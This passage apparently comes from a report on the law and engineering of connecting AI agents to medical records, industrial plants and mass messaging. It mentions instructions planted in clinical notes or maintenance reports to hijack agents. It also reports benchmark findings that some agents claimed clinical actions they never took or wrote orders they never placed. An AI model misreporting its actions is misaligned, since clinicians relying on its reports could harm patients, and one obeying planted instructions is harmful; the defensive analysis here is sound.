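If somebody hijacks the agent and it leaks Ana's record, the vendor has to tell the hospital. The hospital then has to tell Ana and HHS, and the local media if the breach affects more than 500 people in the state. The hospital can pay the vendor to send the notices but remains responsible for them.

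Under HIPAA, it also counts as a breach if the agent opens another patient's chart without a permitted reason, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. There is an exception for a nurse who opens the wrong chart by honest mistake and doesn't use or share the information. It's unclear whether the exception applies to an agent, because it covers staff and people acting under the organisation's authority.

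### When the patient connects the agent

Suppose Ana connects her personal agent to the hospital's records system and approves access to her whole record. The hospital must send the record securely unless Ana asks for an insecure method. If she does, the hospital isn't responsible for interception on the way, as HHS's *What liability does a covered entity face* explains, though it may want to warn her about the risk.

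HIPAA's protection ends when the record reaches the agent's operator. In its guidance on apps, HHS (2019) explains that a hospital generally can't refuse to send a record because it worries about how the app will use it, but the hospital isn't liable for what the app does unless someone supplied the app on the hospital's behalf. According to Inside Privacy, the records company also has no HIPAA liability after delivery if the app is independent and the patient controls it. But if the records company provides its own assistant for the hospital's patients, it remains a business associate and can be liable for the assistant's misuse of the record.

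A federal court narrowed patients' right to send records to third parties in Ciox Health v. Azar (2020), holding that it covers only electronic copies from an electronic health record. HHS's guidance applies only where it is consistent with that order. In November 2026, HHS finalised a revision of HIPAA's Privacy Rule. Its broad definition of an electronic health record includes imaging, laboratory and billing data, according to Pennic (2026) in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. Hospitals will have 15 days to answer a request for records, down from 30, with one possible 30-day extension, and must send records to "personal health applications" free of charge. The rule takes effect in mid-January 2027, and covered entities have until mid-July to comply.

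A personal health application is one that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. The new rule therefore makes it easier to send records to companies outside HIPAA but does not bring those companies under HIPAA.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule fills part of the gap. It covers companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. Ana's agent probably qualifies if it combines her hospital record with data from her watch. An agent that reads one test result in her browser and stores only the conversation is harder to classify.

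If an outsider steals Ana's record from a company the rule covers, the company must notify her and the FTC, and the media if the breach affects 500 or more people in one state. The same duties apply if the company itself shares the record without her authorisation. GoodRx, a prescription discount service, paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2023 after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers and not reporting it. The rule doesn't set security standards or limit what the company may collect. Some states go further, such as Washington, whose My Health My Data Act requires consent for collecting health data beyond what a service needs and lets consumers sue.

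### When a connector sits in between

Many operators use a connector company instead of connecting to hospitals themselves. The connector finds the patient's records at several hospitals, converts them into a common format and passes them on. The law that applies depends on whom the connector works for.

| | Hospital's vendor runs the agent | Patient connects a consumer agent | Connector works for the agent's operator |
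|---|---|---|---|
| **Main federal law** | HIPAA | HIPAA at the hospital, then FTC rules | HIPAA at the hospital, then FTC rules |
| **Who reports a breach of the agent or connector** | The vendor tells the hospital, which tells patients and HHS | The operator tells users and the FTC | The connector tells the operator, which tells users and the FTC |
| **Where HIPAA's protection ends** | It continues along the chain of contracts | When the operator receives the record | When the connector receives the record |

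If the hospital hires the connector, the connector is a business associate and HIPAA covers its copy of the record until it passes the record to Ana's agent. If the connector gives Ana her own account to store her records, the connector itself may have to notify her of a breach. One connector can do all of these jobs for different customers, so the records company should ask which job the connector is doing before issuing a token.

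Contracts can protect medical records where HIPAA doesn't apply. TEFCA, a national network for exchanging health records, requires members that HIPAA doesn't cover to follow much of the law. Those terms would protect Ana's record while such a member held it, but they might not bind another company that received it later.

### What consumer products promise

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, using the connector company b.well to obtain US medical records. OpenAI's head of health, Nate Gross, told reporters that HIPAA doesn't apply to consumer products like this one. OpenAI promised instead to keep health conversations separate from other chats and not to use them to train its foundation models. Anthropic connected Claude to medical records through HealthEx the same month. It also promised not to train on users' health data, and to let users choose what they shared and disconnect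 at any time.

Both companies offer hospitals products covered by business associate contracts. HIPAA may therefore protect Ana's record when her doctor enters it into a model, but not when Ana enters it into the same model at home.

The promises have legal force because the FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers. But they bind each company only to what it chose to promise, and it can promise future users less. Ana would have to read both the connector's policy and the operator's. A records company could help by naming both on its approval page and warning her in one plain sentence that HIPAA won't apply after the transfer.

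Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes, founder of b.well, one of the companies behind these connections, welcomed the November rule but pressed for simpler identity verification and for records that AI can use. Simpler checks would help patients who have to prove who they are to six hospitals, but one successful impersonation could then release the records from all six.

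### The duty not to block

A medical records company has much less freedom to turn agents away than a shop, which can do so under its terms of use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 prohibits information blocking, which the law firm Covington (2026) describes as a practice likely to interfere with access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies. The ban covers care providers, developers of certified records software and networks that exchange records. Developers and networks risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. A hospital can lose some of its Medicare payments, but only if it knew the practice was unreasonable.

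The Cures Act's ban on information blocking has already mattered in a dispute over bots. Real Time Medical Systems analyses nursing homes' records to spot residents whose health is getting worse. Its software logged in to PointClickCare's records system with accounts the nursing homes supplied, until PointClickCare began showing CAPTCHAs that the software couldn't solve. Companies can't sue under the Cures Act itself, so Real Time argued that the information blocking was unfair competition under Maryland law. In March 2025, a federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order against PointClickCare, which had failed to show that an exception was likely to protect it. Real Time was working for the nursing homes, so the case doesn't settle what a records company owes an agent that a patient picks.

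In December 2025, ONC, the HHS office responsible for health information technology, proposed to mention autonomous AI systems explicitly in its definitions of "access" and "use". Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the final rule of October 2026 postponed the information-blocking proposals. The EHR Association (2026), which represents records companies, had raised concerns about them and welcomed the delay.

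Records companies shouldn't take the delay as permission to block agents. According to Covington, ONC proposed the new wording to "emphasize" that the definitions include automated access, which suggests that ONC thinks they already cover it. ONC has also published answers to questions about interference with automation, and McDermott expected those answers and the proposed changes to leave fewer grounds for refusing a request. No court has decided whether turning away a patient's AI agent is information blocking.

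### Legitimate reasons to refuse

The security exception lets a records company restrict access to protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of health information. The restriction must address a specific risk, go no further than that risk requires, and apply to everyone in the same way. The company must also follow a written security policy based on a risk assessment or, if the policy doesn't cover the situation, find that the restriction is necessary and that no reasonable alternative would interfere less with access.

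If an agent using one doctor's account starts downloading 40,000 charts at 3 a.m., the records company can suspend that agent's token while it investigates. The company would struggle to justify suspending every agent, and it would probably lose the exception if it left its own assistant running with the same flaw.

The exception gives the company less room to vet an agent that a patient has chosen. When ONC wrote the rules, it judged that such apps would generally need no security vetting, because the standard interface already protects the hospital's system and patients may accept risks to their own data. The company can still verify the operator's identity, and it can warn patients about an app if the warning is accurate and the company treats all apps alike. A hospital hiring a vendor, by contrast, can review the vendor's agent as thoroughly as it likes before signing.

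Under the privacy exception, the company can withhold information if the law requires a condition that nobody has met. For instance, a state law might require Ana's written consent before the hospital releases her mental health record. The hospital can also refuse if it can't verify that the request comes from Ana, if HIPAA lets it deny her the information, or if she has asked it not to share her records. It can't invent conditions to keep competitors out.

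A separate exception allows temporary limits on an app that slows down the records system. Another lets a company offer a standard method of access if it can't agree on terms for the one requested. The company could use this exception to try to move an agent from copying text off the screen to using a standard interface, where the company can limit the agent's access.

A company can more easily refuse an agent that writes to records than one that only reads them. Under the rules, it can refuse a third party's request to modify health information, unless a care provider is asking its own business associate to allow it. Ana's assistant therefore has no clear right to edit her allergy list, but the hospital can ask its records company to let the hospital's own agent do so. According to AHIMA, an association of health information managers, ONC's proposals would have removed this ground for refusal.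 ONC postponed the proposals, so companies can still use it for now.

### How Europe differs

The GDPR still protects a medical record after a patient sends it to an app. The app's operator needs a legal basis for processing the record and, because health data get special protection, usually the patient's explicit consent. It must also secure the data, respond to deletion requests and report serious breaches to a regulator. A company outside the EU has the same duties if it offers its service to people in the EU. At launch, ChatGPT Health was unavailable in the EU, Switzerland and the UK.

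The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will give patients free and immediate electronic access to their records. The main duties start in March 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in March 2031 for test results, images and discharge reports. Records systems will have to support a common exchange format and log who has looked at each record. Patients will be able to see those logs and hide parts of their records from health professionals.

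Patients will also be able to authorise someone else to view their records, but only a human being. The regulation lets patients have their records sent to another care provider and download a copy. It doesn't give them the American right to have a hospital send records directly to any app they choose. A European patient could give the downloaded copy to an agent, and the GDPR would still bind the agent's operator.

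Europe therefore protects records better after release, while US law makes it easier for patients to use an agent. The US could keep transfers easy and still require the receiving company to meet basic security and consent standards, as Washington State's law partly does.

### How FHIR and SMART limit an agent

Most modern records systems share data through FHIR, a standard that divides a record into typed pieces called resources, such as an allergy, a blood test result or a prescription. Software reads a resource with a GET request and creates one with a POST request. SMART, a set of rules for connecting apps to FHIR systems, uses OAuth tokens whose scopes specify whose records an agent can reach, which resources in those records it can use, and what it can do with them.

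| SMART scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `patient/AllergyIntolerance.rs` | Reading and searching one patient's allergies |
| `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` | Reading and searching one patient's laboratory results, but not their blood pressure readings |
| `user/MedicationRequest.c` | Creating prescriptions for any patient the clinician using the agent may prescribe for |
| `system/*.cruds` | Creating, reading, changing, deleting and searching everything, with no person present |

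The letters c, r, u, d and s stand for create, read, update, delete and search. An agent checking whether a new drug is safe for a patient might need the patient's allergies, diagnoses and current prescriptions, but not their billing history.

These scopes sort data by type, not by sensitivity or purpose. Ana's depression may appear in her diagnoses, her prescriptions and half of her doctors' letters, so withholding one resource may not hide it. Letters and notes also contain text that outside clinics or patients wrote, and an attacker could plant instructions for the agent there. A records company should make free-text notes a separate choice on the approval page.

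### Reading a record and writing to one

US certification rules require an interface that lets outside software read medical records. For now, each records company largely decides what that software can write, but ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* states that the office wants future interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions".

An agent that can read Ana's records may expose her depression, and if it can also change them, it may injure her. It may order penicillin, which a nurse may give her before anybody checks the chart again and sees that she is allergic. It may also delete the allergy from her record, and other hospitals may copy the error before anyone notices. HIPAA requires the hospital to protect records from improper alteration, but Ana would have to seek compensation under malpractice, negligence or product liability law.

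In FHIR, each prescription or test request has an intent field, which can be "proposal", "plan" or "order". A records system can use this field as a safeguard by accepting only proposals from agents and letting a clinician turn one into an order by signing it. The SMART scope for creating prescriptions doesn't distinguish proposals from orders by default, so the records company has to add the check. The clinician should see the proposal beside the patient's allergies and current drugs, because a bare "approve" button would invite the careless approvals common with other agents.

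### How well agents do the work

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic test of agents placing orders. It adapts 100 tasks from real cases in which a family doctor asked a specialist for advice. Each agent worked in a FHIR system containing a real patient's record, with identifying details removed or altered. The agent had to find the relevant history, decide what to do, create any prescriptions, test orders or referrals, and write a note. A task took 27 tool calls on average. The benchmark then checked whether the right orders were in the record system.

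The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 32%. The best open model completed 19%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all three about 10% of the time (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46), so it evidently does some tasks reliably and others hardly ever. A hospital could test which jobs an agent does consistently and allow only those.

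Liu and colleagues divided each task into checkpoints and sorted the ones the agents failed.

| Kind of failure | Average share, all 12 models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Carrying out the action | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Writing the note | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Finding data | 12.4% | 10.0% |

In a closer look at GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the agents rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. They more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the right order in the note but never created it in the system. A doctor who read the note would think the order had been placed. A records system can catch this by showing the agent's note alongside a list of the orders that were actually created.

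These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. In September, *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated consultations in which the agent questioned a patient, ordered tests and recorded a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 got the diagnosis right 90.7% of the time but used every required tool in only 44.1% of cases. It passed 29.4% of cases outright. To pass, it also had to ask about every topic on a clinician's list, a strict standard that a human doctor might not always meet either. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3% of 75 tasks on raw patient data. Many of those tasks involved scans or tissue samples, and the ones on records involved searches and audits, not placing orders.

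Agents that talk to patients have a similar weakness. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), some agents claimed to have taken clinical actions when they had made no tool call. The best models still passed 97% to 99% of conversations, and GPT-5.5 declined to give a beta-blocker to a patient with asthma, as a careful doctor would for Ana.

A clinic that can't send records to an outside AI company may run a small model on its own computers. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave two such models the same tasks five times each. With the larger model on a setting that allows varied answers, all 43 tasks that led to any order produced different sets of orders across the five runs. In 26 of them, the model placed an order in some runs and none in others. On a setting that allows very little variation, 11 of 21 still differed. The study shows that orders can vary between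 runs, but it doesn't measure how often they would with models larger than these two.

The test environment in that study returned "success" for any properly formatted order, including ones that a real records server would have rejected. If a live system did the same, the agent, and then the doctor, would think an order had been placed when it hadn't. The records company should return the real outcome of each request and check for duplicates, because an agent that gets no clear answer may place the order again.

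## Connecting an agent to industrial controls

If an agent gets no reply from a pump and resends a command to increase the pressure, it may raise the pressure twice before anybody looks. A pharmacist, by contrast, may notice if an agent orders a drug twice because a records system didn't reply.

The owner of a plant has most of the legal responsibility for running it safely, whoever or whatever sends the commands. Equipment makers and remote-service firms mostly owe what their contracts with the owner require, although the EU has begun to regulate equipment makers directly. An agent that can change settings can also make a plant's safety calculations invalid, even if every command it sends is within its permissions.

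### From a tool call to a moving pump

At a water company's pumping station, for example, a sensor measures the pressure in the main. A small, rugged computer called a controller compares the reading with a target of 6 bar and adjusts the pump's speed several times a second. Staff watch the readings and alarms on an operator screen, where they can also change the target. If the pressure reaches 10 bar, a safety trip cuts power to the pump. The trip has its own sensor and logic, so it should work even if the controller fails or somebody sets an absurd target.

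An agent built on a language model may take several seconds to respond, which is too slow to do the controller's job. Like the staff, it would normally read the screen and change the target.

Whether a command is safe can depend on the state of the equipment, so the tool has to check that state before it accepts the call. Closing a valve, for example, is harmless while the pump is off but may burst a pipe while the pump is running. The tool should also report what the equipment did, because a controller can accept "close the valve" when the valve is stuck open. And it should accept only absolute values, so that an agent can repeat a command after a lost reply without changing the result. If the agent repeats "raise the pressure by 1 bar", the pressure goes up by 2 bar, but repeating "set the pressure to 7 bar" still sets it to 7 bar.

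### Reading, advising and changing a setting

| The agent | Example | How an error does harm | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads data** | Reports last night's pressures | Staff believe a false all-clear, or an attacker learns how the plant works | Send copies of the data out and allow nothing in |
| **Advises** | Recommends 5 bar at night to save electricity | Staff follow bad advice, or stop listening after too many false alarms | Show the readings behind each recommendation |
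| **Changes a setting** | Sets 5 bar itself | The pressure moves before anybody notices | Fix the permitted range and how fast a value can change |

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. *Principles* recommends pushing data out of the plant's network so that the AI system never has a standing connection into it. An agent that only reads plant data therefore doesn't need access to the network.

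An agent that only advises operators can still do harm through false alarms, which distract them and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns. CISA wants owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a pump breaks down on one day in 1,000, and the agent predicts 95% of breakdowns but also raises a false alarm on 2% of ordinary days. Over 1,000 days it will raise about 20 false alarms and one real one, so about 95% of its alarms will be false and operators may learn to ignore them.

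CISA is most cautious about agents that change settings, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. It advises owners to limit active control by AI without a person involved, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But a person can help only if there is time to decide. Two-person approval suits a planned change, such as a new night-time target, but a pressure surge may be over before the first person has read the message. For events that fast, the plant has to rely on fixed limits and the trip.

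### When an agent invalidates the safety calculation

Engineers call each occasion when a trip has to act a demand. Suppose the pressure at the pumping station reaches 10 bar once every two years on average, which is 0.5 demands a year, and the trip fails to act on 0.005 of demands, or one in 200. Dangerous events then come at a rate of

0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year

or once in 400 years.

The company now lets an agent adjust the pressure to save electricity. The agent stays within its permitted range, but it runs the pumps closer to their limits and changes their speed more often, and the pressure reaches 10 bar five times a year. The multiplication is valid only if demands on the trip are rare, so it can't be repeated here to get 0.025 a year, or once in 40 years. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, limits this "low-demand" method to at most one demand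 a year. Above that, engineers have to work from how often the trip itself breaks down.

This is because a broken trip looks like a working one until a test or a demand exposes it. Suppose the company tests the trip once a year, and hidden faults develop at a rate of 0.01 a year. On average, a fault begins halfway between two tests and stays hidden for six months. The trip is therefore out of action for 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of the time, the figure used above. This assumes that a test will usually find the fault before a demand does. With five demands a year, a demand will usually come first, and the trip won't stop the pump.

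On these assumptions, dangerous events would happen about 0.008 times a year, or once in 125 years. The rate can't rise above 0.01 a year, however many demands the agent causes, because the trip doesn't break more often than that. So the simple multiplication exaggerates the danger, but the station is still more than three times as dangerous as it was.

The trip's safety rating also drops. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. In low-demand use, a trip that fails on between 0.001 and 0.01 of demands qualifies for SIL 2. In high-demand use, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A rate of 0.01 dangerous failures a year is about 1.14 per million hours, so the same trip qualifies only for SIL 1. If the station's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough, relies on SIL 2, the company has to redo the safety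 case and may have to install a second trip or narrow the agent's range.

Both calculations assume the agent and the trip are independent. But frequent shutdowns can wear out a valve or switch and so raise the fault rate. It would be much worse if the agent could reach the trip's settings, since one hijacking could both cause the surge and disable the protection. In 2017, attackers at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety controllers and tried to reprogram them. They were discovered because the controllers shut the plant down. An agent should have no route to the trip, even for maintenance.

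The provider of the control interface can help by counting demands, which are events that require the safety system to act. If a station that normally has one demand every two years has two in the month after an agent is connected, the owner should suspend the agent's write access while engineers find out why.

### How IEC 62443 divides the work

IEC 62443 is the leading series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. According to ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, the plant's owner is accountable for the cybersecurity risk and shares responsibility for security with product suppliers and service providers. Different parts of the series apply to each of them. For instance, Part 2-4 sets out what firms that integrate or maintain a system should be able to do, according to the IEC, which publishes the standards. The last column of the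 table applies these roles to an agent.

| Company | At the pumping station | Main parts | What it could do about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant owner | The water company | 2-1, 3-2 | Decide what the agent may change, and keep the safety case up to date |
| Equipment maker | The controller's manufacturer | 4-1, 4-2 | Identify callers, refuse dangerous values and fix flaws |
| Integrator | The firm that connected the parts | 2-4, 3-3 | Keep the agent away from the trip, and test that it is |
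| Remote-service firm | The firm that looks after the pumps from its own offices | 2-4 | Give each agent its own credential, limited to the contracted work |

A pump maker that sells a monitoring agent with its pumps is both an equipment maker and a remote-service firm.

According to arc42's *IEC 62443*, Part 3-2 covers system design and introduces zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled connection between zones. Safety equipment should have its own zone. If the owner can't separate it from other equipment, the whole zone must meet the safety equipment's needs.

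The water company could put the agent in an outer zone and connect it to the controller through a conduit that passes only two kinds of message, a request for a reading and a new target between 4 and 7 bar. A hijacked agent then couldn't set 12 bar or contact the trip. It could still move the target between 4 and 7 bar every minute, which might cause the extra demands in the calculation above, so the conduit also needs to limit how fast the target can change.

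IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. If a supplier ignores it, a claimant may still cite it in court as evidence of what reasonable care would have involved.

### The North American grid rules

Companies that run the North American power grid must follow security rules known as the CIP standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards bind utilities and other grid companies but not their vendors, so CIP-013 regulates vendors "by proxy, through the utilities", as the consultancy Archer (2019) puts it.

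CIP-013 applies to a utility's more important systems. According to a summary by Texas RE, a regional body that enforces the rules, the utility's plan must cover how vendors will report incidents and known vulnerabilities, how they will tell the utility when one of their staff should lose access, and how the utility will check that software is genuine. That last check works for software that arrives as a file, but not for a vendor's agent that uses a model in the cloud, so the utility's contract should require notice before the model changes.

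CIP-003-9, which took effect on 1 April 2026, brought smaller sites under rules on vendor access. A utility that lets vendors connect remotely must be able to tell when they are connected, disconnect them, and detect malicious traffic. The standard doesn't define "vendor". In *The Lighthouse*, Folkerth advises utilities to treat non-employees as vendors unless they have had the same background checks and training as employees and use equipment the utility manages. An outside firm's AI agent can't pass a background check, so a utility that follows this advice would apply the vendor rules to it.

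The stricter rules for larger sites distinguish between access that a person starts and communication between machines. An agent is hard to classify, since a person may give it a task and it may later connect on its own. Alrich (2016) quotes FERC's warning that a machine might get in "without any access credentials, over an unencrypted channel" where the controls on interactive access didn't apply. NERC later extended the rules on identifying and disconnecting vendors to machine-to-machine sessions. A utility would be wise to make agents meet the requirements for both kinds of access.

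FERC has also approved a stricter standard for smaller sites, CIP-003-11, which isn't yet compulsory. It will require about 1,673 US companies to authenticate remote users, protect those users' credentials in transit, and look for malicious communications in all traffic, not only in vendors' connections. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains that an attacker could do serious damage by striking many small sites at once.

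Agents make that kind of attack easier to imagine. Suppose a service firm uses one agent to manage 300 small solar farms. Losing one farm would hardly affect the grid, but an attacker who hijacked the agent could switch off all 300. The firm could limit how many farms the agent can change in an hour. Looking for malicious traffic may not help, because the attacker's commands would come from the usual address, in the usual format, with a valid token.

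Two people objected that CIP-003-11 requires companies to detect attacks but not to respond within any set time. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans, and left the matter to NERC's further work. NERC is also exploring a separate "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). These standards would suit agents better but are only a proposal.

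### NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU regulates plant owners through the NIS2 Directive and equipment makers through a separate law. NIS2 requires organisations in 18 critical sectors, including energy and water, to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents. These risks include the security of their suppliers, so a water company that uses an agent would have to consider both the agent and the firm that runs it. NIS2 also applies directly to many companies that manage other organisations' IT systems, which could include a remote-service firm.

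NIS2 is a directive, so it takes effect through national laws, which were due in October 2024. The Record reports that Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands were more than 20 months late when the European Commission referred them to the EU's top court. A service firm with customers in several countries may therefore have different duties in each. In January 2026, the Commission proposed amendments that would exempt some organisations but leave the main duties largely unchanged, according to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*.

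The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that this applies to old products too, even ones the maker no longer supports. The other duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to assess the risks of a product's intended and reasonably foreseeable use, ship it with secure settings, control access, protect commands against manipulation, and fix vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases.

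Whether the Act covers an agent depends on who supplies it. A product includes any remote processing it needs to perform one of its functions, if the maker designs that processing or has it designed under its responsibility. If a pump maker sells pumps with its own cloud agent that sets their speed, the agent is probably part of the product. A third party's agent that the customer connects later isn't part of the pump, although it may be a separate product. The pump maker may still have to plan for such agents, because it is foreseeable that customers will connect them.

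Many plants keep equipment for decades, and products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most of the Act unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or changes its intended purpose. Letting agents send commands to an old controller could do either. An integrator that does this and sells the result could take on a manufacturer's duties.

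The EU's AI Act may also apply. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. From December 2027, a supplier of tools for such a system may therefore need the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires.

### What owners should ask of vendors

None of these laws specifies in detail how a vendor should build an agent for a plant. CISA's guidance comes closer, but it is addressed to owners and leaves them to put its recommendations into contracts. CISA advises owners to find out which AI features a product contains and where the model runs, and to require vendors to notify them if they learn that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This notice would cover more than ordinary vulnerability reporting does, because a model can give dangerous advice without any security flaw.

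Owners should also be able to turn the AI features off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. The plant needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. CISA recommends that logs identify the AI system separately from any person or ordinary machine. It also recommends testing first in simulation, then with real hardware outside the live plant, and only then in production.

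A vendor that can't meet these conditions could still offer a read-only product. The conditions matter much more once the agent can move something.

### What industrial agents do so far

Most industrial AI products help people write control software, find faults or plan maintenance. The German manufacturer Siemens sells an assistant that writes code for controllers, and an engineer checks the code before loading it. In May 2025, Siemens announced agents that would carry out whole processes without human intervention. In January 2026, it announced nine more assistants for software that manages product design and production. Honeywell has tested an assistant with TotalEnergies at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The assistant warns operators of trouble before the usual alarms sound, and the operators decide how to respond.

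This pattern fits CISA's guidance, which places language models mainly in a company's business systems, where they may work on data exported from the plant, and simpler predictive models closer to the equipment. CISA also expects vendors to sell devices whose AI can change control settings.

Other kinds of AI have already run equipment. In 2018, Google let an AI system control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a local control system checked against safety limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time. The AI cut the energy used for cooling by about 30%. In 2022, software from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled distillation at a chemical plant for 35 days, adjusting valves that experienced staff had operated by hand. The plant's owner adopted the software permanently the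 following year.

These results are encouraging, but only for a narrow kind of system. Both programs took in measurements and produced settings. Neither read emails, manuals or work orders, where someone could plant an instruction, and each had a small set of actions that engineers could test in advance. An agent that reads a contractor's maintenance report and then adjusts a valve has neither advantage. A plant could instead let the language model propose a goal, such as using less electricity tonight, and leave a tested controller to choose the settings.

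### Are plants safe because they are isolated?

Plant engineers have long relied on keeping control systems separate from the internet. Neither an attacker nor a misbehaving agent on someone else's server can send commands to a controller it can't reach.

Many industrial systems are less isolated than their owners think. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site with no internet connection. It probably arrived on a USB stick, and it showed operators normal readings while the machines were failing. An agent that relied on those readings would also have reported normal operation. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and staff had to run the station by hand. US agencies believed the attackers had found such controllers exposed to the internet, often with the default password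 unchanged.

Connecting an agent also removes some of the isolation that the argument depends on. CISA notes that some industrial devices now include AI features that may need an internet connection. A NERC executive quoted by the American Public Power Association warned that a growing share of the grid's operational technology, including systems run by third parties, falls outside the stricter CIP rules.

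Control systems that are actually isolated are still worth keeping that way. One-way hardware can send readings to an agent and physically block any command from coming back, which preserves most of the benefit of a read-only agent. A plant that needs an agent to change settings can run the agent on the plant's own computers, though the agent may still read an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file somebody brings in.

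### Could an agent make fewer mistakes than an operator?

People make fatal mistakes at controls too. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped liquid into a tower for more than three hours while almost none came out. A faulty instrument showed the level falling, a separate alarm didn't sound, and the control screen didn't show flow in and flow out together. The tower overflowed, and an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

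An agent that compared the two flows could have warned the operators hours earlier. But if the agent had controlled the pumps and trusted the faulty instrument, it might have kept pumping, as the operators did. The outcome depends on whether the agent checks one reading against another, and CISA recommends that staff do the same when they assess an AI system's output.

The benefit of an agent may also shrink over time. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, and can miss a hazard because the AI missed it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation takes over the easy work and leaves people the emergencies, for which they then get less practice. A plant can reduce the problem by having operators regularly run the equipment without the agent.

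Operator error is a good reason to install an agent that monitors the plant and warns the operators, since it adds a second check and leaves them in control. It is a weaker reason to let the agent change settings. An owner who wants to do that should first run the agent alongside the operators for several months without control access, record the changes it would have made, and count how many would have brought the pressure closer to the trip point.

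## Letting an agent message large numbers of people

A US phone company can be liable for calls it only passed on, as in the case of one carrier that transmitted calls imitating Joe Biden's voice to New Hampshire voters in 2024. Companies that carry texts and email have fewer legal duties and mostly follow the industry's own rules. In the US, social platforms largely decide for themselves which automated accounts to allow, while the EU regulates how platforms handle complaints and risks. Most of these rules predate AI agents but still apply to them, because the rules concern the message and its sender, regardless of what software wrote it.

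### When an automated call needs consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restricts calls made with an artificial or prerecorded voice. Orrick's *FCC ruling determines AI calls are subject to TCPA regulations* (2024) explains that a caller generally needs the recipient's prior express consent to use such a voice on a home line. Similar restrictions cover mobiles. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A telemarketer who uses an AI-generated voice therefore needs written consent, even if a live person controls the voice during the call, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out that AI voices in robocalls remain legal within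 these limits, although some headlines reported that the FCC had made them illegal.

A plumber who advertises a mobile number has probably consented to an agent calling it about a leak, but if an agent calls 10,000 mobiles from a purchased list to sell boiler insurance, it probably has no valid consent. Each person on the list who is called can sue for $500, and a court can raise this to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. The 10,000 calls could therefore cost between $5 million and $15 million.

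Trial courts hearing these lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's ruling, because the Supreme Court held in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025) that the agency's interpretation of the TCPA doesn't bind them. A court could decide that an AI voice isn't "artificial", though the ordinary meaning of the word makes that unlikely.

It can also be unclear who legally counts as the sender. In 2015, the FCC treated the messaging app Glide as the sender of invitations because it texted everyone in a user's contact list by default. It treated users of a rival app, TextMe, as the senders of their invitations because they chose the recipients and pressed a button to send. By that reasoning, if an agent decides by itself to contact everyone its user knows, the operator is more likely than the user to count as the sender. A carrier is normally liable under the TCPA only if it was closely involved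 in the calls, or knew that a customer was calling illegally and did nothing.

### How a carrier vouches for a caller

Caller ID is easy to fake, so US carriers have to sign calls on their internet-based networks under a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier that puts a call on the network attaches a signed statement of how much it knows about the caller.

| Level | What the carrier states |
|---|---|
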